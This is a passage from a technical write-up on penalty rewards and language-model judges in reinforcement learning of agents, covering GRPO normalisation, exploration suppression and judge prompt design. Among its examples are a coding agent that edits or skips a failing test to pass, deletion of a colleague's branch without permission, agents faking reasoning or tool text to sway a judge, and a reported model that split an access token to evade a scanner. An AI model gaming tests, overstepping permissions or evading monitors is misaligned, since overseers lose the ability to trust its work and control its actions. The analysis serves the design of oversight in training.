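Here the designer wants the penalty to change the best policy, which rules out potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that never alters the optimum. The penalty weight has to exceed the reward gained by the violation, and that gain varies from task to task. If a task has no clean solution and the shortcut always works, the gain is the whole success reward. A weight above the full range of the task reward is enough in every case, provided the judge never misses a violation. However, such a large weight does harm when the judge flags valid actions.

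Penalty weights that work for invalid actions can be far too small to deter inappropriate ones. In *MAGE*, success and failure are 20 points apart, so a penalty of 0.5 would deter a single forbidden shortcut only if the shortcut raised the chance of success by less than 2.5 percentage points. This is not a flaw in *MAGE*, whose penalty targets invalid moves, but a designer who used the same setting with a judge of inappropriate actions would mostly fail to deter them.

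### How the weight vanishes when outcomes tie

All of this assumes that λ affects the update. In GRPO, it has no effect when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, as noted in the first section.

Suppose the coding agent fails the test in all four attempts, and in one of them it also makes an invalid tool call that costs 0.1. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, with a mean of −0.025. Three attempts lie 0.025 above the mean and one lies 0.075 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.0433, so the advantages are

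0.025 / 0.0433 ≈ +0.58 (three times) and −0.075 / 0.0433 ≈ −1.73

With a penalty of 10, the distances from the mean are 2.5 and 7.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33. The advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. In general, if all G attempts have the same outcome and k of them incur one flag each, then

advantage of a flagged attempt = −√((G − k)/k)

advantage of an unflagged attempt = +√(k/(G − k))

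and λ has dropped out. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which makes a difference only when the penalty is about as tiny.)

The designer sets one penalty weight, but its effect varies by group and is much smaller when outcomes differ. If one of the three clean attempts had passed, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and −0.1. The clean failures would get −0.50 and the flagged failure −0.72, a gap of 0.22. In the tied group, the gap between a clean failure and a flagged one is 2.31, about ten times as large.

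Ties are common on tasks that are very hard or very easy for the agent. If the agent passes 10% of the time and attempts are independent, every attempt fails in about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. On such tasks the penalty dominates the training signal, no matter how small the designer made it.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *Agentic-TTT* does this explicitly to preserve the size of reward differences, following a variant called Dr. GRPO. Three of the four failures then get +0.025 and the other gets −0.075, and a penalty a hundred times larger has a hundred times the effect. *MAGE* gives its normalisation mode as "mean_norm", which suggests the same choice. The drawback is that the division no longer limits the harm from a badly chosen λ.

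Other remedies keep the division but stop it from inflating the penalty. Li and Shi normalise outcomes and penalties separately. The trainer can also normalise the task rewards alone and subtract the penalty from the resulting advantage. A learned estimate of the expected return, as in PPO, avoids the problem because it does not compare attempts within a group. PPO implementations often rescale advantages too, but over a whole batch, where a mixture of outcomes usually keeps the penalty in proportion. Skipping every group with tied outcomes also prevents the inflation, but the agent then learns nothing about its conduct from those groups.

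### Costs that every attempt shares

If every attempt in a group pays the same cost c, subtracting the mean removes it:

(rᵢ − c) − (mean of r − c) = rᵢ − mean of r

The standard deviation does not change either. For example, the reward in *Agentic-TTT* subtracts the score that the untrained model would have earned by answering the question directly. That score is the same for all eight attempts at a question, so it does not affect their advantages.

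A penalty that no action can avoid gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, so it does no harm if that penalty cancels out. A penalty that the agent could avoid but currently never does is more of a problem. If the agent deletes the branch in all four attempts, all four receive the penalty λ and the update is zero. The agent can learn from the penalty only when at least one attempt in the group leaves the branch alone.

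Groups with both kinds of attempt turn up occasionally, and without the division they compensate for the others. On average over many groups of size G, the mean-centred update is (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient of the penalised reward, so its direction is right. But if the agent deletes the branch 99% of the time, only about 4% of groups of four are mixed, and learning is slow and noisy.

Subtracting the penalty after centring changes this. Four deletions would then each receive −λ, and the update would lower their probability in favour of actions that the agent did not sample, without any evidence that those actions are better. *Agentic-TTT* treats its computing cost this way in one set of experiments, subtracting it directly from the advantage.

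### Experiments on the penalty weight

Few experiments vary the weight and keep everything else fixed. *Agentic-TTT* compared weights of 0 and 0.15 with three training runs each, and tested every trained model on the same 176 questions. The task score rose by 0.043, as the first section reported, with standard deviations across runs of 0.027 and 0.012. That gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which is suggestive at best with three runs per setting. The fall in the share of attempts that used up all six actions is better supported, at more than six standard errors. Since the experiment tried only one weight above 0, it does not show whether 0.05 or 0.5 would have done better.

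*Productive State-Space Exploration* reports three penalty weights, as fractions of the success reward. A weight of 1/10 destabilised training, 1/100 did no better than the baseline, and 1/40 gave a clear improvement. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but its training records suggest why the range is so narrow. Early in training, an agent without the penalty took about 47 steps per episode, and about 33 of them (70%) repeated an earlier observation. At a weight of 1/10, the penalties for those steps would have totalled 3.3 times the success reward, when the agent was succeeding in only 11% of episodes. The total would have been 0.8 times the success reward at 1/40 and a third of it at 1/100.

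The same work compares weights of 0 and 1/40 in more detail. Both agents started from the same small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) with the same random seed, so they saw the same household tasks in the same order. After 50 training steps, their success rates on validation tasks were close, at 28% without the penalty and 32% with it. After 100 steps, the success rate on 128 test episodes in familiar scenes was 39.1% without the penalty and 57.8% with it. In unfamiliar scenes, the rates were 34.4% and 52.3%. The share of actions whose preconditions held rose from 68.0% to 82.4% in familiar scenes.

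These gaps are too large to come from the choice of test episodes. But each weight had only one training run, so an unknown share of the gaps could be due to random variation between runs. The penalty also applied to every repeated observation, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of penalising invalid actions.

Rombach and colleagues changed the value that their gate assigns to an invalid diagram. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, after fine-tuning both on example diagrams, and tested them on 105 written descriptions. Scores are averages over the valid diagrams:

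| Model | Value for an invalid diagram | Valid diagrams | Rule-following | Readability | Match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Qwen | 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 |
| Llama | −1 | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Llama | 0 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 |

Without the negative value, Qwen came to use a single diagram template whatever the description called for. The template was small and easy to read, and it satisfied about 12 of the 16 notation rules. The standard deviation of the rule-following score was only 0.002. Llama's scores did not differ significantly between the two settings.

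Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept Qwen's diagrams varied, because different processes need different structures to be valid, but their own counts make this doubtful. The template was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so a policy that used it would almost never have been penalised. Training without the penalty got stuck on the template, although other diagrams would have earned a higher reward. Even with each invalid diagram counted as 0, the template averaged 0.746 over the three scores, against 0.762 for the Qwen model trained with the penalty.

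Their explanation for Llama has a similar problem. Only 36 of the fine-tuned Llama's 105 diagrams were valid, yet they argue that the penalty was redundant because fine-tuning had already made invalid diagrams rare. A simpler reading is that the gate to 0 was already a heavy penalty, since a valid diagram earned about 0.8 and an invalid one earned nothing. That difference was enough to raise the number of valid diagrams to 99.

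Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the comparison, since their training method compares groups of four and divides as GRPO does. Suppose a group has three valid diagrams worth 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and one invalid one. If the invalid diagram is worth 0, the advantages are +0.64, +0.58, +0.52 and −1.73. If it is worth −1, they are +0.60, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73. The invalid diagram's advantage stays the same, but the spread among the valid ones shrinks by more than half. The negative value may therefore have helped Qwen by reducing how strongly training favoured diagrams that scored slightly higher, though nobody has tested this.

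The collapse may also have happened by chance. Two of the reward settings were mathematically identical and differed only in how the code computed them. When training started from Llama without the fine-tuning on diagrams, one of them ended with 39 valid diagrams and the other with 88. Because runs with the same reward can differ this much, a single Qwen run per setting cannot establish that the missing penalty caused the collapse.

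## How does a correct penalty affect exploration?

A correct penalty on invalid actions leaves the best policy unchanged, as proved in the previous section, but training may not find that policy. An agent learns which actions are useful by trying them, which is called exploration, and a penalty lowers the reward for some of those trials. If most of the agent's early attempts are invalid, the quickest way to raise its reward is to stop trying actions that risk a penalty. It may then never discover what those actions could have earned.

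The experiments below use programs to identify which actions or outputs to penalise, so any damage comes from the penalty itself and not from a language model's errors.

### Harvesting resources in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón made the original comparison in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent gets a reward of 1 when its worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker returns it to base. A total reward of 40 counts as solving the task, and a game lasts at most 200 steps.

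Every action must name a square that holds one of the agent's own units. Usually only two squares do, so a random choice is right one time in eight on a 4×4 map (2 of 16 squares) and about one time in 300 on a 24×24 map (2 of 576). The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and each setting had four runs. The table gives the average task return at the end of training.

| Map | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | No penalty | Masking |
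|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

The smallest map gives the clearest evidence that a correct penalty can do harm. A penalty of 0.01 improved on no penalty, while a penalty of 1 reduced the return to zero. An agent that picks squares at random on this map makes about 175 invalid choices in a 200-step game. At a penalty of 1, the penalties total 175, over four times the reward for the whole task. At 0.1 they total 17.5, and at 0.01 only 1.75. With the largest penalty, an agent can gain far more by avoiding invalid actions, even if it does nothing useful, than by harvesting, which probably explains the lost return. The largest penalty weight in *Productive State-Space Exploration* probably destabilised training for the same reason.

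On the larger maps, the penalty cannot be the main cause of failure, because agents without one did just as badly. But the two groups failed in different ways. On the 24×24 map, agents without a penalty named an invalid square in about 198 of 200 steps, so they hardly acted. Agents with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 almost never named an invalid square by the end, yet still harvested next to nothing. They had learned which units they could command but not what to do with them. The game includes an order to do nothing, which would be a safe choice for such an agent, but Huang and Ontañón do not report which orders their agents gave.

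The penalised agents failed even though they did earn some rewards. On the three larger maps, they earned their first one after 0.4% to 3.4% of training on average, or roughly 2,000 to 17,000 steps, while masked agents needed 250 to 400 steps. The penalised agents' early successes were evidently too rare for them to learn from.

### Attacking a simulated network

A later experiment found an even sharper contrast in a different kind of task. CyberBattleSim is a simulator in which an agent plays an attacker who tries to take over the machines in a computer network. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, trained an attacker on an undefended network of ten machines, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Most of the possible actions are invalid at any moment, and the simulator crashes if it receives one. They therefore wrote software that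 replaces each invalid action with a random valid one, and compared three ways of rewarding the agent when this happens:

| Reward after an invalid action | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the substitute action earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

With the penalty, the attacker used only actions that were always valid, even though they earned no reward. It never used "connect", the action that takes over another machine with stolen credentials, because most combinations of machine, port and credential are invalid. Without "connect", it could not spread through the network.

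Kunz and colleagues attribute the middle score to misleading feedback. When a substitute action happened to earn a reward, the agent received credit for the invalid action it had chosen. Giving 0 instead removed that false credit without penalising the agent for trying an unfamiliar action. In the previous section's terms, this is a gate to 0, so it still discourages invalid actions whenever a valid one would have earned a reward.

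The ranking of the two higher scores, 283 and 359, is less certain than the gap between them and 0. Kunz and colleagues used the zero reward for all their later agents. One of these, trained by the same method on the undefended network, scored 321, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±34. A repeat of the comparison might therefore show a smaller gap between the two higher scores.

### How training suppresses an action before its first use

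"Connect" was sometimes valid while the agent was learning. A different problem arises when an action is invalid in every state the agent has visited but becomes essential later. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that training can make such an action improbable before the agent reaches the state that requires it.

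Their example is a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" works only on the staircase, and the agent has not got there yet. The policy gives each action a score in each state and converts the scores into probabilities:

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

π(a | s) = exp(z_a(s)) / (sum of exp(z_j(s)) over all n actions)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describes the state, and w_a is a list of weights for action a. All the scores start equal, so every action begins with probability 1/n. Because the weights for "descend" are the same in every state, updating them in the corridor also changes the action's score on the staircase.

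The theorem has two conditions. The first is dominance, which means that the action is worse than the best valid action in every state visited so far, so its advantage is negative. The second is overlap, which means that the features of the staircase resemble those of the corridor enough to make κ positive in the formula below.

The proof follows the effect of one update. In the corridor, the update pushes the weights for "descend" away from the corridor's features. With α for the step size, s\* for the staircase and an average E taken over visited states, this lowers the score of "descend" on the staircase by

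κ = α · φ(s\*) · E[π(a | s) · |A(s, a)| · φ(s)]

After many updates the score has fallen by the sum of these amounts, K. Meanwhile the scores of other actions have changed too. In any state, the changes across all n actions add up to zero, because the average advantage under the policy is zero. The exponentials of n numbers that add up to zero have a sum of at least n, and this sum is what divides the action's own exponential when the policy computes its probability. So when the agent first reaches the staircase,

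π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

With 10 actions and K = 3, the probability of descending has dropped from 0.1 to at most 0.005. If the policy stopped changing at that point, the agent would need about 200 tries on the staircase, on average, to descend once, compared with 10 before training.

No penalty appears in this argument. An invalid action that merely wastes a step already has a negative advantage. A penalty makes the advantage more negative and so speeds up the suppression. Suppose a correct judge flags every invalid action, and the policy gives those actions a total probability p in some state. The penalty lowers the expected return of each invalid action by λ and the policy's average by λp. If later penalties are left aside, the new advantage is

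A′(s, a) = A(s, a) − λ(1 − p)

For example, if the advantage is −0.05 without a penalty, and invalid actions have a total probability of 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 makes the advantage −0.15. If that held in every visited state, κ would be three times as large at first. This prediction follows from the formula, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test it by varying the penalty. Rescaling advantages, as many versions of PPO do, would weaken the effect.

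Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, which overstates how fast it happens. The bound is exponential in K, but K grows more slowly as the action becomes rarer, because κ contains the action's current probability. If the staircase and the corridor have identical features and the advantage stays about the same size, K grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of updates. The bound then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

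The proof requires the action to be worse than some alternative in every state the agent has visited, which can be true of an inappropriate action as well as an invalid one. Suppose the coding agent is penalised each time it deletes a colleague's branch without permission, and no training task includes a user who grants permission. Even though every flag is correct, the agent may become reluctant to delete a branch when a user asks it to, to the extent that the model represents the two situations similarly. The proof's numerical bound does not apply directly to a language model, which starts with very unequal probabilities and builds each action from many tokens.

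### Tests in Craftax and MiniHack

To test the theorem, Zabounidis and colleagues compared agents with and without a mask in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. Only about five to eight actions are valid in a typical state. "Descend", for example, requires the agent to stand on a ladder after killing at least eight monsters on that floor. Invalid actions do nothing and earn 0, so the unmasked agents received no penalty.

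Without a mask, the agent's probability of descending in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, and recovered only once the agent reached ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a smaller game of rooms and doors, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both actions kept probabilities between about 0.5 and 1 where they were valid.

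Zabounidis and colleagues also checked the overlap condition by correlating the network's internal activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. They report correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 in the networks they trained, so the networks did represent the two kinds of state similarly. The correlation for "descend" without a mask was lower, at about 0.3.

The effect on the final result was much smaller than the drop in probability suggests. After a billion steps, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 in Craftax without a mask and 45.6 with one. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, the same type of network scored slightly higher without the mask (19.2 against 18.9). In MiniHack, agents with and without a mask reached nearly the highest possible score, but the unmasked ones took longer. With the strongest network, they needed 84% of training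 to reach a return of 1, against 63% with a mask.

Suppression therefore mainly delayed the Craftax agents, which had a billion steps in which to recover. Language-model agents train on far fewer episodes because each one is expensive, so a similar delay might last for their entire training.

### Format and code penalties in language models

A pretrained language model already produces many valid actions, so it starts with fewer penalties and more successes to learn from than the agents in these games. Penalties can still restrict what it tries, and the published results are mixed.

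Penalties most clearly damage exploration in *zero RL*, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compares a reward for correct answers alone with one that also gives −1 to any response in the wrong format. Many pretrained models cannot follow the format reliably at first, so they are penalised even when their reasoning is correct. If a wrong answer in the right format earns 0, it scores higher than a correct answer in the wrong format. In the weaker models, training improved the format but not the answers, and eventually collapsed. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, did worse later in training.

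Penalising code that failed to run did not improve accuracy in *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), which trained models to solve competition mathematics problems with a code interpreter. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. In the variant with the penalty, a response lost a further 0.5 if it contained code that failed to run. Li, Zou and Liu hypothesise that the penalty may have encouraged models to write overly simple code, which rarely fails but is seldom useful for solving the problem.

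The way GRPO compares attempts makes the hypothesis plausible. *ToRL* samples 16 attempts at each problem. When all 16 are wrong, only the penalty separates their rewards, so the update favours attempts whose code ran, however trivial, and attempts with no code. The penalty may also have been unnecessary. In the main experiments, which did not use it, the share of responses with code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 training steps, and a growing proportion of that code ran without errors. The task reward already encouraged working code, because such code helps to produce correct answers.

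Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that a gentler rule helped on the same kind of task. Their penalty applies only if every piece of code in a response fails, and they introduced it to stop the model from endlessly repeating failed code. Peak accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was 43.1% with a penalty of 0.1 and 37.9% without a penalty. A penalty of 0.5 gave erratic results, but that run started from a different model, so the size of the penalty may not be the reason.

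This penalty is smaller, and it also allows trial and error, because the model can run code that fails, read the error message and correct the code without being penalised. *ToRL* by default allows one call to the interpreter per response, so a model whose only call fails has no chance to recover. A designer who wants to preserve exploration could penalise an agent only when it fails to recover from an invalid action, instead of for every invalid action. Nobody has compared the two rules with everything else held fixed.

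Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger penalty in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* without obvious trouble. They trained small language models on simple choice problems and noughts and crosses, and subtracted 5 from the reward when a response contained no recognisable action. They describe this penalty as essential and say that the models learned to produce valid actions early on. A model could easily meet the requirement without giving anything up, since it could reason in any way as long as it ended with "ACTION=" and its choice. Once the model had learned this, the penalty rarely applied.

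Some penalties are necessary because nothing else in the reward discourages invalid output. *CodeScaler* (2026) replaces the usual tests of generated code with a trained model that scores the code without running it. Broken code would fail a test, but the scoring model may give it a high score if it looks plausible. *CodeScaler* therefore checks the syntax first and penalises any response from which it cannot extract usable code.

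Designers must also decide how much weight to give validity relative to the task itself. *ToolRL* (2025) tested giving correct tool use and correct format the same maximum reward, and the results favoured giving correct tool use more weight. It also tests schedules that emphasise format early in training and correctness later, on the theory that format is easier to learn. *SimpleRL-Zoo* advises against emphasising format early for models that cannot yet follow it, because this discourages their correct attempts.

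### Protecting exploration

Masking is the most direct remedy, because an agent that cannot choose an invalid action learns nothing harmful from it. In μRTS, masked agents solved the task on every map, even though the mask covered only the choice of units and left other invalid orders possible. Its main limits are that the designer must know in advance which actions are valid and that the agent may come to depend on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the larger maps this was still far better than any penalised agent, but on the smallest map an agent trained with the 0.01 penalty achieved the full 40 without a mask.

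In Craftax, agents trained with a mask depended on it completely, scoring −0.9 without it. To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues added a validity predictor, a set of small classifiers that share the policy's features and estimate which actions are valid in the current state. During training, the agent uses the true mask while the predictor learns from the same validity labels. The predictor's training gives the most weight to mistakes that would most change the agent's behaviour. After training, its predictions replace the true mask.

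With this method, the strongest type of network scored 43.2 in Craftax. This restores the masked agent's performance, but only to about the level of an agent that never had a mask, which scored 43.9. The same network scored 48.8 with the true mask, so the predictor's errors lowered the score even though it was about 99% accurate. The method also needs exact validity labels for training. Zabounidis and colleagues expect noisy labels to make the predictor worse, which matters if the labels come from a language-model judge.

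Another common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds to the objective an amount proportional to how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With β for the size of the bonus and r_max for the largest reward in one step, Zabounidis and colleagues derive a minimum probability for the suppressed action:

π(a | s\*) ≥ exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

At ordinary settings, the guaranteed minimum probability is too small to matter. Huang and Ontañón used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which gives a minimum of e^(−10,000) if the largest reward is 1. To guarantee even a probability of 0.001, β would have to be about 14.5, or 1,450 times larger, and the agent would then have little reason to prefer good actions to bad ones. The derivation is also doubtful because it relies on the bonus acting in the state the agent has not yet reached, where no updates occur. In practice, a bonus can still slow the suppression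 by keeping the action more probable in the states the agent does visit. The penalised agents in μRTS all had a bonus, but it was not enough to prevent them from failing.

A designer can also reward the agent for trying new things. Schmied and colleagues gave a bonus of 1 for each action not yet tried in the episode. In problems with ten buttons, this raised the share that the trained model tried from about 50% to 70%, and the model made better choices overall. Every button was safe to press, but in the coding example the same bonus would reward the first deletion of a colleague's branch. The agent would still gain 0.6 after a penalty of 0.4, so the bonus would have to exclude flagged actions.

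For a language model, the simplest remedy may be to list the legal actions in the prompt, so that it does not have to discover them by making mistakes. Schmied and colleagues tested this in noughts and crosses, where a move is illegal if the square is taken. They trained a two-billion-parameter model against an opponent that moved at random, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The model's average return was 0.15 before training. After training, it was 0.75 with the legal moves in the prompt and 0.45 without them.

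A board with nine squares has a short list of valid moves, but a coding agent can write any command, and a schema of its tools does not show which files exist. A list also does not guarantee valid actions, since the household agents described earlier had one and still made some invalid choices. And a list of what the environment can carry out would include the command that deletes the colleague's branch. Somebody would have to judge whether the agent is allowed to use that command before leaving it out.

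## How is a language model set up as the judge?

The designer has to decide what to include in the prompt, what to ask the language model, how to turn its reply into a flag, and how often to run it. These choices determine which actions lose reward. In most published designs, the model judges whether an action was useful, not whether it was valid or appropriate, but the designers faced the same choices.

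### What the judge sees

Suppose the user has asked the coding agent to fix the test and delete any merged branches, and the agent deletes a branch called "fix-login". The sensible verdict changes as the prompt gains information:

| Added to the prompt | What it shows | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | A command that deletes a branch | Cannot tell |
| The state | A colleague made the last commit on the branch | Flag |
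| The user's instructions | The agent may delete merged branches | Pass, if this one was merged |
| The history | The agent never checked whether it was merged | Flag |
| The result | It was merged, and nobody lost any work | Depends on the norm |

In the last row, the agent was careless but lucky. A judge that sees the result may excuse the action because it turned out well. The judge should rely on what the agent knew when it acted if the designer wants to discourage carelessness, but it needs to see the result if the designer wants to discourage damage.

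Longer prompts cost more. Tool outputs can contain text meant to manipulate the judge, so Anthropic withholds them from its run-time classifier. Some designs show the judge the agent's reasoning, which the agent can learn to fake.

A training judge can also use information the agent lacked when it acted. *CriticSearch* (2025) trains agents to answer questions by searching. After each episode, a language model scores every search, with the correct answer and the later steps in its prompt. Removing the correct answer made the scores agree moderately less with human annotations. The agent trained with these scores also did somewhat worse, but it still beat one trained on the outcome reward alone.

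If the judge knows more than the agent, the same action in the same apparent situation is sometimes flagged and sometimes not. The agent learns from the average:

expected penalty = λ · P(flag | s, a)

Suppose 30% of the branches that look abandoned contain unmerged work, and the judge flags exactly the deletions of those branches. The average penalty for deleting without checking is then 0.3λ, so if λ is large enough, the agent earns more reward by checking first. If it cannot check, it can only learn to leave all such branches alone.

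### What the judge is asked

The simplest question is whether the action was acceptable, but a "no" then covers both a mistyped command and a deleted branch. Two separate questions allow two penalty weights:

r′ = r − λ₁ · F_invalid − λ₂ · F_inappropriate

A penalty weight that suits failed commands can be far too small to deter a violation that increases the agent's reward. A program can often check whether an action is valid, so the language model only has to judge whether it is appropriate.

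The closest published design to a judged penalty on single actions also asks two questions, though both concern usefulness. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, train a model that answers questions about images by cropping them and searching for images and text. Before the main training, a teacher model lists the N necessary steps for each question, with the goal of each step, the tool to use and the information to extract. During training, a frozen judge model answers two yes/no questions about each tool call:

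- Did the agent's stated intent and its call aim at one of the listed goals?
- Did the agent's reasoning after the call capture the necessary information?

The answers determine a process reward, which the trainer adds to the rewards for a correct answer and correct format:

R = (1/N) · [(1 − λ_g) · I + λ_g · H − λ_g · M − λ_d · D]

Here I is the number of necessary items extracted, H is the number of different goals targeted, M is the number of calls that match no goal, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. Suppose a question has two necessary steps and the agent makes three calls. The first matches one goal and extracts its information, the second matches no goal, and the third repeats the first. The process reward is then (1 − λ_g − λ_d)/2, so the second call lowers the reward by λ_g/2 and the third lowers it by λ_d/2.

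This formula subtracts λ_d/N from the reward when the agent searches again for the same goal, even if the first search found nothing and the second uses a better query. The penalty also affects every call in the attempt, not only the one that caused it, because the whole attempt receives one advantage, as in basic GRPO.

When a design combines two questions, errors on either one can affect the result. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) counts a round of searching as a contribution only if it found new, relevant evidence and the reasoning was correct. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of good rounds, independently of the other, 9.75% of good rounds would lose their credit.

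### How the judge answers

A yes/no answer converts directly into F, but it hides any doubt. A graded score can preserve the doubt, as in the evaluator that Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use for agents that operate websites. Their method never changes the model's weights. After each episode, a language model scores every step, and the system stores each action with its discounted return. When the agent later reaches a similar state, the system estimates each candidate action's advantage Â from the stored returns and adjusts the action's score before the agent chooses:

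z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · Â(s, a)

Here β sets the strength of the adjustment. For each step, the evaluator describes what happened, decides whether the action was useful, and states how certain it is. The prompt then fixes the score:

| | Certain | Somewhat uncertain | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Harmful or useless | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A score of 0 means the action had no real effect, its effect was immediately undone, or the evaluator could not tell.

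The size of the score reflects how certain the evaluator is, regardless of how severe the mistake is. An obviously pointless click gets −3, while an action that may have deleted the only copy of a password file gets −1 if the evaluator is very unsure. That may be acceptable for finding efficient routes through a website, but a judge of inappropriate actions should rate severity separately. The designer could then multiply the severity rating by the probability that the action was wrong.

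The discount factor for the website tasks is 0.1, so a score of −3 lowers the return of the previous action by only 0.3. An action's stored return therefore comes almost entirely from its own score, and the effect of a mistaken score shrinks only when the system averages over similar cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator that assigns credit wrongly can make the policy worse. The agent's average success rate was 46.98%, compared with 35.63% for the same model without any learning. This improvement supports the method as a whole but does not measure the evaluator's accuracy.

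For text adventure games, the same work uses another scoring prompt, which instructs the evaluator to score on the scale of the game's own rewards and to judge each action by its full chain of consequences. The evaluator does not have to detect invalid commands, because the agent can choose only from the game engine's list of valid ones.

If the judge may abstain, the designer has to decide how to handle abstentions. Setting F to 0 leaves every action that the judge cannot assess unpenalised, while setting it to 1 penalises the agent because the judge could not decide. Passing the case to a stronger model avoids both problems but costs more. A failed call to the judge is different from an abstention and should not silently count as a pass. The software library AgentTune stops with an error if a reward function fails, because its developers consider training on a broken reward signal worse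 than a crash.

### Where the threshold lies

Suppose the judge gives a probability q that the action is unacceptable. Let c_M be the cost of a miss and c_F the cost of a false alarm. On average, flagging the action costs (1 − q) · c_F and letting it pass costs q · c_M, so the designer should flag it when

q > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

The threshold is 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if the reverse is true. One judge may therefore need a low threshold for deleting credentials and a high one for editing source files. How bad each error is also differs between training and real use. In a sandbox, a missed deletion destroys nothing of value, and the harm comes from what the agent learns when it isn't penalised.

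The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 70% of the actions rated 0.7 are unacceptable. A designer can check this on a labelled sample. A judge that answers only yes or no still has a threshold, set by wording such as "clearly" or "might", but that threshold is harder to measure and adjust.

Subtracting λq from the reward avoids the need for a threshold, but it penalises the agent even when q is small. With λ = 0.4, thirty harmless actions that the judge rates at 0.1 would incur a total penalty of 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for passing the test, so the agent could raise its reward by taking fewer actions.

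Ranking attempts against each other is a poor basis for a penalty. AgentTune's judge can score a group of attempts in one prompt and rank them in strict order, which its developers consider a better signal for GRPO. But one attempt comes last even if they are all harmless. A penalty must be based on an absolute standard that every attempt can meet.

### One action or a whole attempt

Judging each action separately shows which one was at fault, but can miss a violation spread over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split an access token into two pieces to get it past a scanner, and argues that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable. A judge that sees the whole attempt is more likely to detect such a violation, but if it returns only one verdict, the trainer cannot tell which actions to discourage.

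A judge can also read the whole attempt and then score each step, as the evaluators in *CriticSearch* and *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* do. This lets it detect violations that span several steps and identify where they occurred, but knowing the outcome may influence its scores. Per-step scores are useful only if the training algorithm gives each step its own advantage, which basic GRPO does not.

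### A poor prompt and a better one

Suppose the user writes "Fix the failing test in tests/test_invoice.py." The error message shows that the fault lies in a rounding function in src/money.py, a file the user never mentioned. A designer in a hurry might write this prompt and penalise every "no":

> A user gave a coding agent this request: {request}
> The agent took this action: {action}
> Did the user ask for this action? Answer yes or no.

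A better prompt gives the judge the record and explains what counts as authorised:

> Below are a user's request, the project's rules, the agent's earlier actions with their results, and one new action. Decide whether the new action goes beyond what the user authorised.
> The user authorises any step the task needs, including edits to files the request does not name. Unless the request or the rules allow it, the user does not authorise changes to other people's work, or edits that make a test pass without fixing the fault.
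> Quote the line of the record that best supports your answer. Then answer WITHIN, BEYOND or CANNOT TELL.
> {request} {rules} {history} {action}

The wording of the two prompts invites these verdicts, though a real model would sometimes depart from them:

| Edit | Poor prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the rounding function in src/money.py | Flag | Pass |
| Change the test settings so that the failing test is skipped | Flag | Flag |
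| Change the expected total in tests/test_invoice.py so that the test passes | Pass | Flag |
| Rewrite src/dates.py, which nothing in the record connects to the test | Flag | Cannot tell |

A judge that follows the poor prompt literally flags the correct repair, because the user did not ask for an edit to src/money.py. It probably passes the doctored test, because the user mentioned that file. If every version makes the test pass, the repair earns 1 − λ and the doctored test earns 1. The agent then does best by cheating, however small the penalty, and a larger penalty widens the gap.

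With the better prompt, the judge can connect the edit to the error message, but only if the history includes tool outputs. If a designer withholds them to keep out hostile text, the judge will answer "cannot tell" more often, including for some correct repairs.

### Running the judge during training

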